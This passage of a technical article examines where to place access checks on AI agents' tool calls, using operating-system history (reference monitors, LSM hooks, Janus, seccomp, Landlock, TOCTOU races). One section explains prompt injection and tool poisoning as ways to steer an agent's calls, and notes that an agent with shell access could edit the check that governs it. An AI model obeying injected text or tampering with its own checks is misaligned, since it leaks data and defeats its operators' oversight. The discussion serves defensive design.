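# Where to place access checks on the tool calls of AI agents

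## What an access check is, and what happens in a tool call

An access check is a computer system's decision, made before an operation, about whether a given subject may perform that operation on a given object. Operating systems make such decisions when a program opens a file, for example. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on its output. It files documents, sends mail or changes databases through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments. Whoever builds or runs an agent has to choose where software will check these requests between the model's output and the resulting operation. Designers of operating systems have faced that choice since the early 1970s, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

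### Subjects, objects and rules

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the basic terms for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A subject is a user or program that can use the system's resources. An object is anything a subject can reach: data, programs, devices, memory and other subjects. The permissions form a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists the operations that the subject may perform on the object, such as read, write or execute.

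Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder offered a picture that is still useful in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Each object has a wall around it with a door, and a guard stands at the door. The guard needs to know who may enter and have a reliable way to identify whoever comes to the door. Identifying them is authentication, a separate problem that Anderson's scheme assumes the system has already solved.

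Access rules differ in who may change them. Under discretionary control, the creator of an object can change its rules, as when an employee shares a file with a colleague. Under mandatory control, a central authority sets the rules and an object's owner cannot change them. NIST's *mandatory access control (MAC)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, gives a military example. The owner of a top-secret file can neither decide who holds a top-secret clearance nor downgrade the file to secret. A stricter definition in the same entry adds that a subject with legitimate access may not pass the information to unauthorized subjects, grant its privileges to others or change the security labels. It also allows an organisation to exempt named "trusted subjects" from some or all of these limits.

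The difference matters most when a program misuses the rights of the person who runs it. Saylor Academy's *Mandatory Access Control (MAC) and Discretionary Access Control (DAC)* describes a Trojan horse as a program with a useful function and a hidden one that uses the user's legitimate authorizations. Suppose the hidden function reads a sensitive file and copies the contents to a place where others can read them. Each step passes a discretionary check, because the user has the right to read the file and write the copy.

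A mandatory rule can stop the copy. The Bell-LaPadula scheme, described in notes from Rutgers University, gives every subject and object a label made of a level, such as Secret, and a set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. A program can read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's, and can write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's. A program running with a Secret label therefore cannot write to a Confidential file, regardless of what its user wants or what its hidden function does.

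### The reference monitor

Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs of his own. Its answer was the reference monitor, a component that compares every reference by any program to any program, data or device with a list of authorized references. (Anderson kept a second name, reference validation mechanism, for the hardware and software that carry out the idea; here "reference monitor" covers both.) The component has to meet three requirements:

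- It must be tamper-proof, because nobody can rely on a check that an attacker can rewrite.
- The system must invoke it on every access.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that the other two requirements hold.

The check must run on every access. If a system suspends it for some programs, Anderson wrote, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to test. His example was GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a device, however, the program had to go through the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. The supervisor did not itself qualify as a reference monitor, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000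 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

Saltzer and Schroeder made constant invocation a design principle called complete mediation, which requires the system to check authority on every access to every object. They meant it to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and it depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They were sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

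Their principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the task needs. This limits the damage when a check required by complete mediation passes something it should have stopped. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that a design that breaks one of their principles deserves a careful second look but may be acceptable.

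### Deciding and enforcing

Deciding whether an access is permitted and enforcing that decision are separate jobs that different pieces of code can do. Linux is a clear example.

In 2001 the US National Security Agency presented SELinux, a set of mandatory controls for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, did not want to choose between SELinux and several rival projects, so he favoured a general framework that could support any of them. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting framework, known as LSM. It consists mainly of hooks, which are calls that developers place at chosen points in a program. Just before the kernel accesses an internal object, an LSM hook calls a security module to check whether the subject may perform the requested operation on that object.

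Wright and colleagues give the example of creating a directory. The kernel first applies its ordinary discretionary checks. If those would allow the new directory, the kernel calls the hook and passes it the parent directory, the entry for the new directory and its access mode. The module returns either permission or an error. If it returns an error, the kernel doesn't create the directory and returns the error to the program that made the request. The kernel thus enforces the module's decision, but with a few exceptions a module can only refuse requests that the kernel would otherwise grant.

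The deciding half has two parts. UC Riverside's lecture slides *Linux Security Modules* (2025) describe a hook function that turns the incoming request into a query naming the subject, object and operation, and a separate authorization function that compares the query with the policy. If the query names the wrong object, the check can give the wrong result even when the policy is correct.

*Linux Security Modules*, a chapter of the kernel's documentation by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, states that the Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework provides no additional security by itself; its hooks need a module with a policy behind them. The main users are mandatory access control systems such as SELinux, Smack, Tomoyo and AppArmor, according to *Linux Security Module Usage*, also in the kernel documentation. Having many hooks also does not prove complete mediation, which means that every access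 is checked. The UC Riverside slides report that Cowan, one of the lead developers, answered "We don't" when asked how they knew that LSM achieved it.

### From the model's text to the changed state

A language model by itself only produces text. It can list the steps of a task, but the user has to carry them out one by one, as Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. In an agent, the steps are carried out by a harness, an ordinary program around the model that reads its tool calls, runs them and returns the results.

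For example, a company's agent might have a tool called `publish_file(file, folder)`, which places a file from the company's document store in a shared folder. The company's one rule for this tool is that it may not put confidential files in folders that anyone outside the staff can read. An employee asks the agent to put the quarterly forecast, which is confidential, where the sales team will find it. A typical call runs as follows.

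1. The harness requests a list of tools from a tool server, the program that offers them. It puts their names, descriptions and parameter schemas into the model's input, together with the employee's request.
2. The model generates text that contains a tool call: the name `publish_file` and two arguments, the file "forecast" and the folder "Sales".
3. The harness parses the text. It picks out the call and can verify that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form.
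4. The harness dispatches the call, which means that it selects the server, packs the request into a message and sends it. Some installations put a gateway here, a proxy between the harness and the tool servers through which tool calls pass.
5. The tool server runs its code for `publish_file`. That code usually sends a request of its own to a back-end, in this case the document store, often with credentials that the server holds.
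6. The document store finds the file and the folder that the two names refer to and places the file in the folder. The state has changed, and everyone who can read the folder can now read the forecast.
7. The server returns a result. The harness adds it to the model's input, and the model generates either another tool call or an answer to the employee.

Parsing checks only the form of a request, so a request that parses may still be forbidden. Two short strings are not enough to determine whether the rule allows this call. That depends on the forecast's label and on who can read the Sales folder, and the document store holds both facts. Any check that runs before the call reaches the document store has to fetch these facts or rely on someone else's copy of them.

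Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for traffic between the harness and the tool server. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 as a common interface for finding and calling tools on separate servers. The current version, from July 2026, makes the protocol stateless by removing the opening handshake and the session, according to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries its own protocol version and a statement of what the client can do. Credentials also count as part of the request under the rules for listing tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and a server may show a caller only the tools that the caller's authorization covers. The server must still refuse a call to a tool it left off the list, because shortening the list is not itself an access check.

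General permission to use `publish_file` also doesn't settle whether this file may go into this folder. In an April 2026 post, Microsoft observes that MCP has no built-in point where software checks a call against a policy before the call runs, taking into account the agent, the tool, the arguments and the time. Microsoft has an interest in saying so because it publishes a toolkit to fill the gap, but the steps above support the claim, since a call can go from the model to the document store without anything applying the company's rule.

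### Why an instruction to the model is not a check

The easiest way to apply the rule is to write it into the model's instructions: never publish confidential files to folders that outsiders can read. The model will often comply, and will refuse an employee who requests otherwise. But this approach is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows text it received as data as if it were an instruction. The operator's rule, the employee's request and the contents of every document the agent has opened all reach the model as one stream of text. Training makes a model more likely to give the operator's words more weight, but nothing in that stream prevents a sentence in a document from changing the next tool call. The injected text can come from a web page, an e-mail, the result of an earlier tool call or the description of a tool. Microsoft lists the last of these as tool poisoning.

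The outcome resembles a Trojan horse because someone who lacks the agent's authority directs how the agent uses it. However, the hidden function can arrive in an ordinary document after the company has installed the program.

In a published test, Microsoft ran 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid, against an agent that relied only on safety instructions in its prompt, and found a policy violation rate of 26.67 per cent. This is a poor estimate for any other system, because the test was small and internal, Microsoft makes an alternative to relying on instructions, and the rate would change with the model and the prompts. The argument against relying on instructions doesn't depend on the exact rate, because an attacker who can try again needs to succeed only once.

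A model's refusal meets none of Anderson's requirements. Text from outside can change what the model does, so the refusal is not tamper-proof. It is not always invoked, because a request that reaches the tool server from another program never passes through the model. Nobody can test a large language model completely. The rule is not mandatory either, because anyone who finds persuasive enough wording can waive it. Refusals are still worth having because they reduce the number of bad requests that a real check must catch.

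An attacker could write text to persuade a model to allow a call, but could not persuade an ordinary program in the path of the call. Taneja and Weber (2026), whose company makes such a program, keep every model out of the decision for this reason in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. They concede that their check, which runs on the agent's machine, falls short of Anderson's standard. An agent that can run shell commands there could edit the configuration that installs the check, or reach a tool by a path that the check does not cover. They write that full tamper-resistance would require a monitor outside the agent's reach.

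The company therefore needs a check in ordinary software for `publish_file`. Wherever the company puts it, whether the check protects the forecast depends on whether every route to the shared folder passes through it and whether its answer still holds when the tool acts. Model Context Protocol (2026) states that an action a user starts from a tool's own graphical interface goes through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call, but a nightly job inside the document store that publishes files by itself may not go through any such path. The check's answer may also be out of date by the time the file reaches the Sales folder, because a colleague may have opened that folder to outside partners after the check ran.

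## Where a check can stand on the way to an operation

The placement of an access check is the point at which it runs on the path from a request to the resulting change of state. For `publish_file`, that path starts with the model's text and ends when the document store puts the forecast in the Sales folder. A check in the harness runs near the start and a check inside the document store runs near the end. Both can apply the same rule and still protect the forecast to different degrees, for three reasons:

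- Different information is available to them. The harness has two names, and only the document store has the label and the list of readers.
- Different routes pass them. The agent's own calls go through the harness, but a request from another program does not.
- Different amounts of time and work follow them. While a call travels from the harness to the store, someone can rename the folder or let new readers in.

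Operating systems are useful for comparing placements because designers have put checks at both ends of a similar path. A Linux program opens a file by making a system call (a request to the kernel) that includes the file's path name. According to Wright and colleagues, the kernel then looks up the inode (its internal record of the file), tests for errors, applies the ordinary discretionary checks and accesses the inode. An additional check can run at the system-call entry, before all of these steps, or inside the kernel, just before the access.

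### Checking at the system-call entry

Checking at the entry, usually called interposition, is easy to install. The kernel finds the code for each system call in a table, and a loadable module can overwrite the table's entries without changing the kernel's source. Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards, in *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework* (2002), also considered the system call interface a convenient place for checks because every operation on security-sensitive data eventually had to go through it.

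Janus was a tool for confining untrusted programs. When a confined program tried to open a file, a kernel module paused the program before the call ran and notified a separate monitor process. The monitor fetched the details of the call and compared them with a policy file. If the policy allowed the call, the kernel ran it. Otherwise, the program received an error.

In *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), Garfinkel, one of the developers of Janus, sorted the mistakes they had made over several versions into five kinds. The first was duplicating the operating system's information and functions. The monitor ran outside the kernel, so it kept its own record of which protocol each network socket used. The developers had overlooked some system calls that could make this record wrong. When it was wrong, Janus could let a program attach a socket to a network port that the policy prohibited for that socket's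 protocol. Experienced Unix programmers had written the code and others had reviewed it, but nobody noticed the error until a rewrite several years later.

Path names caused similar trouble. To compare `../foo` with its policy, Janus had to work out which file the name referred to. That depends on the requesting program's current directory and root directory, which may differ from the monitor's. The developers eventually stopped imitating the kernel and had Janus query it for a socket's protocol and call the kernel's own code to resolve names. This also made the policy engine several hundred lines shorter.

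Janus also missed indirect routes to resources. A tool may guard the calls that open, rename and delete files, but a program can still create a file by crashing, because the kernel may save a copy of the program's memory to disk. A program can also receive an open file from another process, or get a more privileged service to fetch information for it. That service is then a confused deputy, a program led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. These routes all involve system calls somewhere, but checking every call protects the resource only if whoever writes the policy recognises which calls can affect it.

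Race conditions were a third problem. After the monitor checked a call but before the kernel executed it, other processes could change what a path name referred to or alter the call's arguments in shared memory. Janus did not support multithreaded programs because threads share even more state.

The remaining two kinds of mistake came from refusing calls. Garfinkel describes three successive attempts to block unsafe uses of symbolic links, which are file-system entries that point to another path. Each attempt left a hole, because links may exist before the program starts, other processes can create them, and any directory along a path can be a link. Refusing a call can also make a program less secure. Many programs start with administrator rights and give them up through a system call, without verifying that the call succeeded. If the sandbox refuses that call, the program keeps running with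 rights it was meant to give up. Garfinkel found this flaw in several common FreeBSD services and recommended either allowing such calls or stopping the program.

By then Janus had moved part of its work into the kernel. Its kernel module had fewer than 2,000 lines, and about a quarter of them copied arguments to memory that the confined program could not alter. Garfinkel left open whether the system-call boundary was still the best place for a check, and named LSM as a possible foundation for a cleaner design.

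Linux's current system-call filter, seccomp, avoids the race over arguments by examining less. A seccomp filter receives the call's number and arguments as plain values, and cannot follow a pointer, an argument that holds only the memory address of the data. Path names reach the kernel as pointers, so a filter can block the opening of files in general but cannot distinguish one file from another. On processors with several conventions for making system calls, the same number may stand for different calls, so the filter has to test which convention is in use. The kernel documentation page *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and suggests combining it with other protections, possibly including an LSM.

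### Checking next to the object

When the kernel reaches an LSM hook, it has already resolved the path name to an inode, which the hook passes to the security module. The module doesn't have to interpret the name again, and a program gains nothing by changing what the name refers to, provided that the kernel then uses the same inode. Jaeger and colleagues give this as the main security advantage of hooks inside the kernel. The kernel also makes each check as it takes the corresponding step, so opening one file can involve separate checks for searching a directory, following a link and opening the file.

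The hook comes after the ordinary permission tests for a more practical reason. The Linux kernel mixes access decisions with tests for other errors and abandons a request as soon as one of them fails. Letting modules overrule those refusals would require many more hooks. Wright and colleagues considered moving all access decisions into modules, which would have allowed a wider variety of decisions. They decided against it because the change would have affected large parts of the kernel and almost certainly introduced security bugs. The order therefore reflects what kernel developers could accept in 2002 and was not the only secure design.

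The LSM designers chose how deep to place the hook for each operation separately. The kernel already called a general function, `permission`, when creating a directory, and LSM has a hook there. But that function does not receive the type of operation or the name and mode of the new file. Another function, `may_create`, is closer to the operation but still lacks the mode and the precise type. The designers therefore added a hook immediately before the call that creates the directory, with the same arguments as that call. For routing tables and other low-level network components, detailed hooks would have required too many changes, so LSM checks those at a higher level, which leaves more opportunity for the facts to change after the check.

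The hooks slow the system only slightly. In the LSM team's tests, compiling the kernel took at most 0.3 per cent longer. A web server handled roughly 5 to 7 per cent fewer connections per second, or 1 to 2 per cent fewer without the hooks in the packet-filtering code. These figures exclude the work of enforcing a demanding policy. With SELinux loaded, the loss rose to about 16 per cent on one processor and 21 per cent on two. All these figures come from 2002 hardware and kernels.

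Verifying the hooks is the larger difficulty. Jaeger and colleagues counted 216 hooks in the LSM version of Linux 2.4.16, which called 153 different authorization functions. Any function in the kernel may access sensitive data, so a reviewer has no single boundary at which to confirm that every access passes a hook. They concluded that verifying the hooks by hand was impractical. A correct set of hooks may also become inadequate later, because a developer who reorganises kernel code can open an unchecked path to an operation that could previously be reached only after a check. The LSM designers had used their kernels but had not tested them systematically. Analysis tools that Jaeger's group built led to five new or revised hooks.

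This makes it hard to meet Anderson's third requirement, that people be able to analyse the whole reference monitor. A security module can be small, but whether its hooks are in the right places depends on the much larger kernel around them.

| Criterion | At the system-call entry | In the kernel, next to the object |
|---|---|---|
| Information available to the check | The call's number and raw arguments, such as a path name | The subject, the operation and the resolved object |
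| Routes that pass the check | Requests that arrive as system calls, through one interface | Every route on which developers have put a hook, at hundreds of places |
| What can still change | What a name refers to, arguments in shared memory, the current directory | Much less, if the kernel uses the same object that the module checked |

A check close to the operation is better for judging a particular file, and it leaves less time for the facts to change before the operation runs. A check at the entry point makes it easier to establish that every call is checked, but only if there is no other way to reach the operation.

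### A second entry to the same kernel

Linux programs can now also request operations through io_uring, an interface for fast input and output. The program places requests, such as opening a file or creating a network socket, in a queue called a ring, which the kernel reads. Phoronix's *SELinux/LSM/Smack Controls + Auditing For IO_uring Comes With Linux 5.16* quotes a pull request in which the developers who added security controls for io_uring operations stressed that these operations "are *not* syscalls". A seccomp filter can examine the system call that sets up a ring, but not the individual requests that the program later puts in it.

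Software that runs containers (isolated groups of programs) often relies on seccomp. According to Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support*, if filtering was critical, such software had to block the setup call and do without io_uring. The interface had its own filter, but it could only switch each kind of operation on or off, and it had to be in place before the ring started working.

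Axboe's patches add finer filters that can, for example, allow sockets for some protocols and refuse others. They run after the kernel has copied the request's data into its own memory, so the program cannot change the data between the filter and the operation. Child processes inherit their parent's filters, and any filter added later can only restrict operations further. Torvalds merged the patches on 10 February 2026 (*History log of /linux/io_uring/bpf_filter.h*), in time for the first test release of Linux 7.0. Axboe's examples for opening files concern the call's options, so these filters do not replace a check on the file itself.

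The hooks inside the kernel needed less repair. The pull request for Linux 5.16 listed two things io_uring lacked: audit records, and hooks for its unusual features, such as overriding credentials. This implies that the existing hooks covered ordinary operations, which reach the same kernel objects however the request arrives.

The gap over credentials was still serious. A ring takes on the credentials of the process that creates it, and another process with different credentials may share the ring. A hook next to the file could then have the right file and operation but the wrong subject, so being close to the object does not by itself establish who made the request. The patch *[RFC PATCH 7/9] lsm,io_uring* warned that such sharing could bypass a security module's policy, and added two hooks to control it.

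### Having the right check on the path

Even if every route to an operation has a check, that check may test the wrong permission. *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) therefore distinguishes complete mediation from complete authorization. Complete mediation requires only that some check comes before every sensitive operation, while complete authorization also requires those checks to enforce all the permissions the operation needs. If the kernel checks a program's permission to read a file and then lets it write to the file, it has mediated the write without properly authorizing it.

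Likewise, a gateway can mediate every `publish_file` call and still authorize it incompletely if it confirms only that the agent may use the tool. The general `permission` hook had a similar limitation for new directories. It was on the path to the operation, but it did not give a module the new directory's name and mode, so the module could not enforce a rule that depended on them.

To establish mediation, a reviewer has to find where the kernel obtains, checks and uses each object. Every path between obtaining an object and using it must contain a check. After the check, the code must not assign a different object to the same variable, or the kernel will use an object that the check did not cover. Zhang and colleagues made the task manageable by concentrating on twelve types of kernel data, including files, processes and sockets. They did not consider bugs that let a program reach sensitive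 data without going through these types.

Establishing authorization also requires a list of the permissions each operation needs, which they found harder to obtain than the proof of mediation. They derived the list by observing a running kernel, assuming that most hooks were already correct and that errors would show up as anomalies. This method can reveal a path that lacks a check found on neighbouring paths, but it is less likely to reveal a permission that developers forgot to check everywhere.

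If no existing hook makes the right check possible, someone has to propose a new one. The Linux kernel's *Linux Security Module Subsystem* contains the maintainers' rules for such proposals, which Moore (2023), in *ANN: new LSM guidelines*, circulated to developers in August 2023. Their purpose is to limit unnecessary changes to the set of hooks:

- A new hook must be general enough for several security modules to use, even if only one does so at first.
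- Its documentation must cover at least its parameters, return values and purpose, and any special considerations for the code that calls it and for the modules behind it.
- At least one security module in the kernel must make meaningful use of it. Modules that people maintain outside the kernel do not count, and neither does the BPF LSM, which the rules class as a pass-through.

Maintainers and reviewers can still reject a hook that meets these requirements. Reviewers can judge the hook's meaning against the required working module. Because of this requirement, an operation may have no hook until a module in the kernel needs one. The listed requirements do not include showing that the new hook covers every route to the operation.

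## The gap between the check and the operation

An access check shows whether an operation is allowed at the moment the check runs. The check-to-use gap is the time between that moment and the operation. This gap allows a flaw usually called "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* (Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, 2008) quotes McPhee's 1974 definition, in which someone changes the facts that a validity check relied on before the operation that depends on it, and the system performs an invalid operation.

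The gap can do harm only if three conditions hold together:

- The decision rests on state that can change, such as what a name refers to or who can read a folder.
- Time passes between the decision and the operation.
- Someone else can change the state during that time.

*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) gives two conditions for a race condition in a Unix program. The programming condition is that the program has an interval between a check and the operation that relies on it. A reviewer can find this interval in the source code. The environmental condition is that an untrusted user can change the relevant state during the interval, and this depends on the machine. The same program may be safe where only trusted users can write to the directories it uses, and unsafe elsewhere.

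Suppose that at 14:00 a gateway looks up the two arguments of `publish_file`, the forecast and the Sales folder, in the document store. The forecast is confidential and only staff can read the folder, so the gateway allows the call, which then waits for a manager's approval. At 14:03, an authorized colleague opens the folder to an outside partner. The manager approves the call at 14:05, the store writes the forecast to the folder, and the partner can read it. This happens even though the company's rule was sound, the gateway applied it correctly and nobody attacked the system.

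The same leak can have causes unrelated to the gap. If the rule had counted partners as staff, the gateway would have allowed the call even with the partner already in the folder, and the company would need a better rule. If the colleague had shared the folder at 14:10, after the agent's write, the write itself would have complied with the rule. Sharing the folder would have caused the leak, and preventing that requires a check on the sharing operation. If the company revokes the agent's permission the next day, the earlier write was still authorized, and the company can decide separately whether to undo it.

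A confused deputy can arise without a change of state, but Bishop and Dilger's main example shows how a gap between the check and the operation can also produce one. A Unix program with administrator rights has to save data in a file for an ordinary user. Without a check, it could overwrite any file the user named, so it checks whether the user could write to the file and then opens it. If the name comes to refer to a different file between these two steps, the program opens a file it never checked, and the user benefits from its administrator rights.

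### Looking up a name twice

Most reported cases involve file names. GCVE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 1,408 vulnerabilities of this type in July 2026. MITRE's *CWE-367*, the standard catalogue entry for the flaw, notes that reports nearly always concern symbolic links, but that other cases are likely in code written to be secure.

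A Unix program can refer to a file by its path name or by a file descriptor, the number the program receives when it opens the file. Path names cause trouble because the kernel follows the path from directory to directory each time a program uses it, and any entry along the way may have changed since the last time. A descriptor leads directly to the file. Bishop and Dilger concluded that two calls using the same path name may reach different objects, while two calls using the same descriptor reach the same one. The conclusion about descriptors can fail in a program with several threads, because one thread can make a descriptor refer to another file while a second thread is using it. Researchers found a fault of this kind in Linux's own hooks in 2002.

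Linux developers discussed double lookups again in January 2026, in connection with Landlock, an LSM that lets an ordinary program restrict its own access to files and networks. Landlock did not yet cover connections to named Unix sockets, which appear in the file system and let programs on the same machine communicate. Noack (2026), in *[PATCH v8 00/12] landlock*, explains that a program could use such a socket to escape its Landlock sandbox if the service behind it ran commands for its clients.

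Landlock's rules refer to directories, so its check needs the path that led to the socket. The kernel resolves this path when it makes the connection, but the existing socket hooks did not pass it to security modules. The listening socket records its own path, but the service may see a different file system layout from its client, so that path may mean nothing in the client's rules. Suess, in *[RFC PATCH 0/1] lsm*, therefore proposed a new hook inside the function that resolves the path.

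Kuniyuki Iwashima, a reviewer, preferred to use the existing hooks if only Landlock needed the check. Landlock could resolve the name again and compare the inode it found with the one the kernel had found. If they differed, something had changed between the two lookups.

Noack (2026), in a reply to Iwashima, argued that neither result of this comparison would be reliable. Different inodes do not mean that Landlock should refuse the connection, because services often replace their socket when they restart, and the rules may permit both the old and the new one.

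Even if Landlock's lookup and the kernel's reach the same inode, Landlock may still need to refuse the connection. Suppose a socket has entries in two directories. Unix permissions let the user into only the first, and Landlock allows connections only through the second, so the user should not be able to connect through either. But if another program swaps the directories between the lookups, the kernel's lookup can go through the first and pass the Unix permissions, while Landlock's goes through the second and passes Landlock's rule. Both lookups end at the same inode, so comparing inodes does not reveal the swap, and the user gets a connection that no single lookup would have permitted.

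Noack admitted that the example was artificial, but it still shows that two lookups followed by a comparison are weaker than one lookup. Salaün (2026), who maintains Landlock, also preferred a hook that avoided the race by design to code that tried to detect it. He accepted that someone could rename the socket while the new hook was running. Landlock's rule applies to the path at the time of the connection, so a later rename does not violate it. The check only has to use the same path as the kernel's own lookup.

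The developers chose the new hook, which receives the path the kernel has just resolved. Salaün submitted it for Linux 7.1 on 9 April 2026 in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1*.

The hook left a smaller gap, because Landlock also has to read data belonging to the socket at the other end, and that socket can close after the lookup. A reviewer of *[PATCH v5 2/9] landlock* pointed out that Landlock must lock the socket and confirm that it is still alive before reading the data. The next version did so. The version after that held the lock for as long as Landlock used the data, because the kernel could otherwise free the memory too early. Suess (2026), in *[PATCH v7 01/11] lsm*, leaves locking the other socket to each security module that uses the hook, so another module could have the same bug.

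### How likely a change is

Suppose that changes which would reverse the check's answer arrive at random and independently, at an average rate *r*. Divide a gap of length *w* into *n* equal slices. If *n* is large, the chance of no change in one slice is about 1 − *rw*/*n*. The chance of no change in any slice is (1 − *rw*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−*rw*) as *n* grows. The chance of at least one change during the gap is therefore:

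P = 1 − exp(−*r* *w*)

When *rw* is small, this is almost equal to *rw*, so a gap half as long carries half the risk. At an average of one change an hour, the formula gives these results:

| Length of the gap | Chance of a change in one call | Calls affected, on average, at 1,000 calls a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | About 3 in a billion | One in roughly 1,000 years |
| 1 second | 0.03 per cent | One every three or four days |
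| 5 minutes | 8 per cent | 80 a day |
| 1 hour | 63 per cent | 632 a day |

Two steps inside a program might be ten microseconds apart, while the wait for the manager's approval in the example is five minutes. A designer could reasonably ignore the risk of an accidental change during the shorter gap, but not during the longer one.

These figures understate the risk when an adversary chooses the timing. Someone who knows when the check runs can make the change just afterwards, so the average rate no longer applies. An adversary can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

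An adversary may also be able to lengthen the gap. Tsafrir and colleagues describe how this defeated a defence that Dean and Hu proposed in 2004. Dean and Hu's program repeated the check and the opening of the file many times, and went ahead only if it got the same file every time. An attacker with a chance *p* of winning one race would have to win *k* races in a row, with a chance of *p*ᵏ, which is one in ten million when *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 7. In 2005, Borisov and colleagues showed that an attacker could supply a file name that was very slow to resolve and track the program's progress. This raised *p* almost to 1, so *p*ᵏ stays close to 1 even if the program adds more races.

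Even without an adversary, the activity that changes the state may also lengthen the gap. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage of this kind in October 2025. Several copies of a program applied plans for the network addresses of a database service. Each copy checked once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the one in place. A copy has to wait and retry when another is updating the same address, so the updates that make its check outdated can also delay it. One copy met unusually long delays, and a second copy applied a newer plan in the meantime. The delayed copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the service's regional endpoint. Customers had trouble reaching the database for almost three hours. The check was on a plan's age rather than anyone's permission,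 but it failed in the same way as an outdated access check.

### Ways to close the gap

The check can pass the resolved object to the operation, so that nothing looks up the name again. The new Landlock hook gets the same result by checking the path that the kernel has already resolved. This remedy works only if the operation accepts a resolved object. Bishop and Dilger distinguish a change in what a name refers to from a change in the object itself, and the remedy prevents only the first. If the gateway replaces "Sales" with the folder's permanent identifier, nobody can divert the forecast by renaming folders, but the colleague can still give a partner access to the correct folder. The object may also lack information that the decision needs. Tsafrir and colleagues give the example of a file whose permissions let anyone read it, inside a directory that only its owner may enter. A check of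 the file's permissions alone would wrongly allow other users to read it.

Another remedy is to check again just before the change becomes final. At 14:05 the store would find the partner among the folder's readers and refuse the write. This works only if the second check uses current facts and nothing can change between it and the write. Otherwise the second check only shortens the gap, which MITRE says may make an attack harder but does not fix the flaw. A check after the write can reveal the exposure, but by then the partner may have read the forecast.

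When many machines hold copies of the access lists, it is hard to guarantee that a check uses a current one. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres et al., 2019) describes Google's system for this problem. If Alice removes Bob from a document's readers and Charlie then adds new text, a check against an old copy of the list could let Bob read that text. To prevent this, the system issues a timestamp when Charlie makes the change, and later checks on that version must use an access list at least as recent as the timestamp.

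The component that performs the operation can also make the check and the operation one indivisible step. A Unix program with administrator rights can open a file using the ordinary user's rights, so the kernel checks those rights as it opens the file. For the forecast, the document store would check the label and the list of readers in the same transaction that places the file in the folder. This requires the store to have the company's rule and all the facts needed to apply it. The check must also be inside the transaction. Amazon's program updated each address in a transaction, but it had made its check beforehand.

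Indivisible steps also help when two copies of the same request arrive at the same time. GCVE lists a July 2026 flaw in a login component that issued single-use codes. The component looked up a code and then deleted it, so two requests could both find and use it. If one step deletes the code and reports whether it was there, only one request can succeed.

Finally, a program can hold a lock over both steps, which keeps others from changing the state until the operation finishes. MITRE stresses that the program must take the lock before the check, since a later lock may preserve a state that nobody has checked. This works only if everyone who can change the relevant facts uses the same lock, and the lock covers all of those facts. A lock on the Sales folder doesn't help if the colleague adds the partner to a staff group that can already read the folder. The component making the check must also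 be able to take the lock, and a gateway usually cannot lock folders in someone else's document store. A check inside the kernel often can take the lock, but other threads may then have to wait until the check finishes.

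## Checking while a lock is held

In 2025 and 2026, Linux developers argued over whether the checks on mounting file systems should run while a lock is held. This would make other threads wait for the check as well as the operation.

Mounting a file system attaches it to a directory, so that its files appear there. A bind mount makes an existing directory appear in a second place. Either operation can change which file a path leads to, so a program that could mount freely might bypass rules that refer to paths. Landlock blocks all mounting by the programs it confines, while AppArmor and Tomoyo check each request against a policy.

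### One hook for six operations

For the `mount` system call, the kernel consulted security modules through a single hook, `security_sb_mount()`, at the top of a function called `path_mount()`. Song Liu is the kernel developer behind the redesign. Liu (2026), in *[PATCH v5 0/8] lsm*, lists six operations that went through this hook:

- mounting a new file system
- making a bind mount
- moving a mount
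- remounting, which changes a file system's options
- reconfiguring, which changes the flags of one mount
- changing a mount's propagation type, which determines whether the kernel copies later mounts to other places

The kernel called the hook before separating these operations, so each module had to work out from the flags which one the caller wanted. Oloumi (2025), in *[PATCH v3 1/2] fs*, had proposed a separate hook for bind mounts, pointing out that the existing one ran before the kernel had determined the type of mount. The kernel also called the existing hook before its ordinary test of whether the user may mount anything, which reverses the usual order in LSM.

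The hook also left a gap between the check and the use, because it passed the source of a bind mount or a move as text. AppArmor and Tomoyo resolved the text to a directory, and the kernel later resolved it again, possibly to a different directory.

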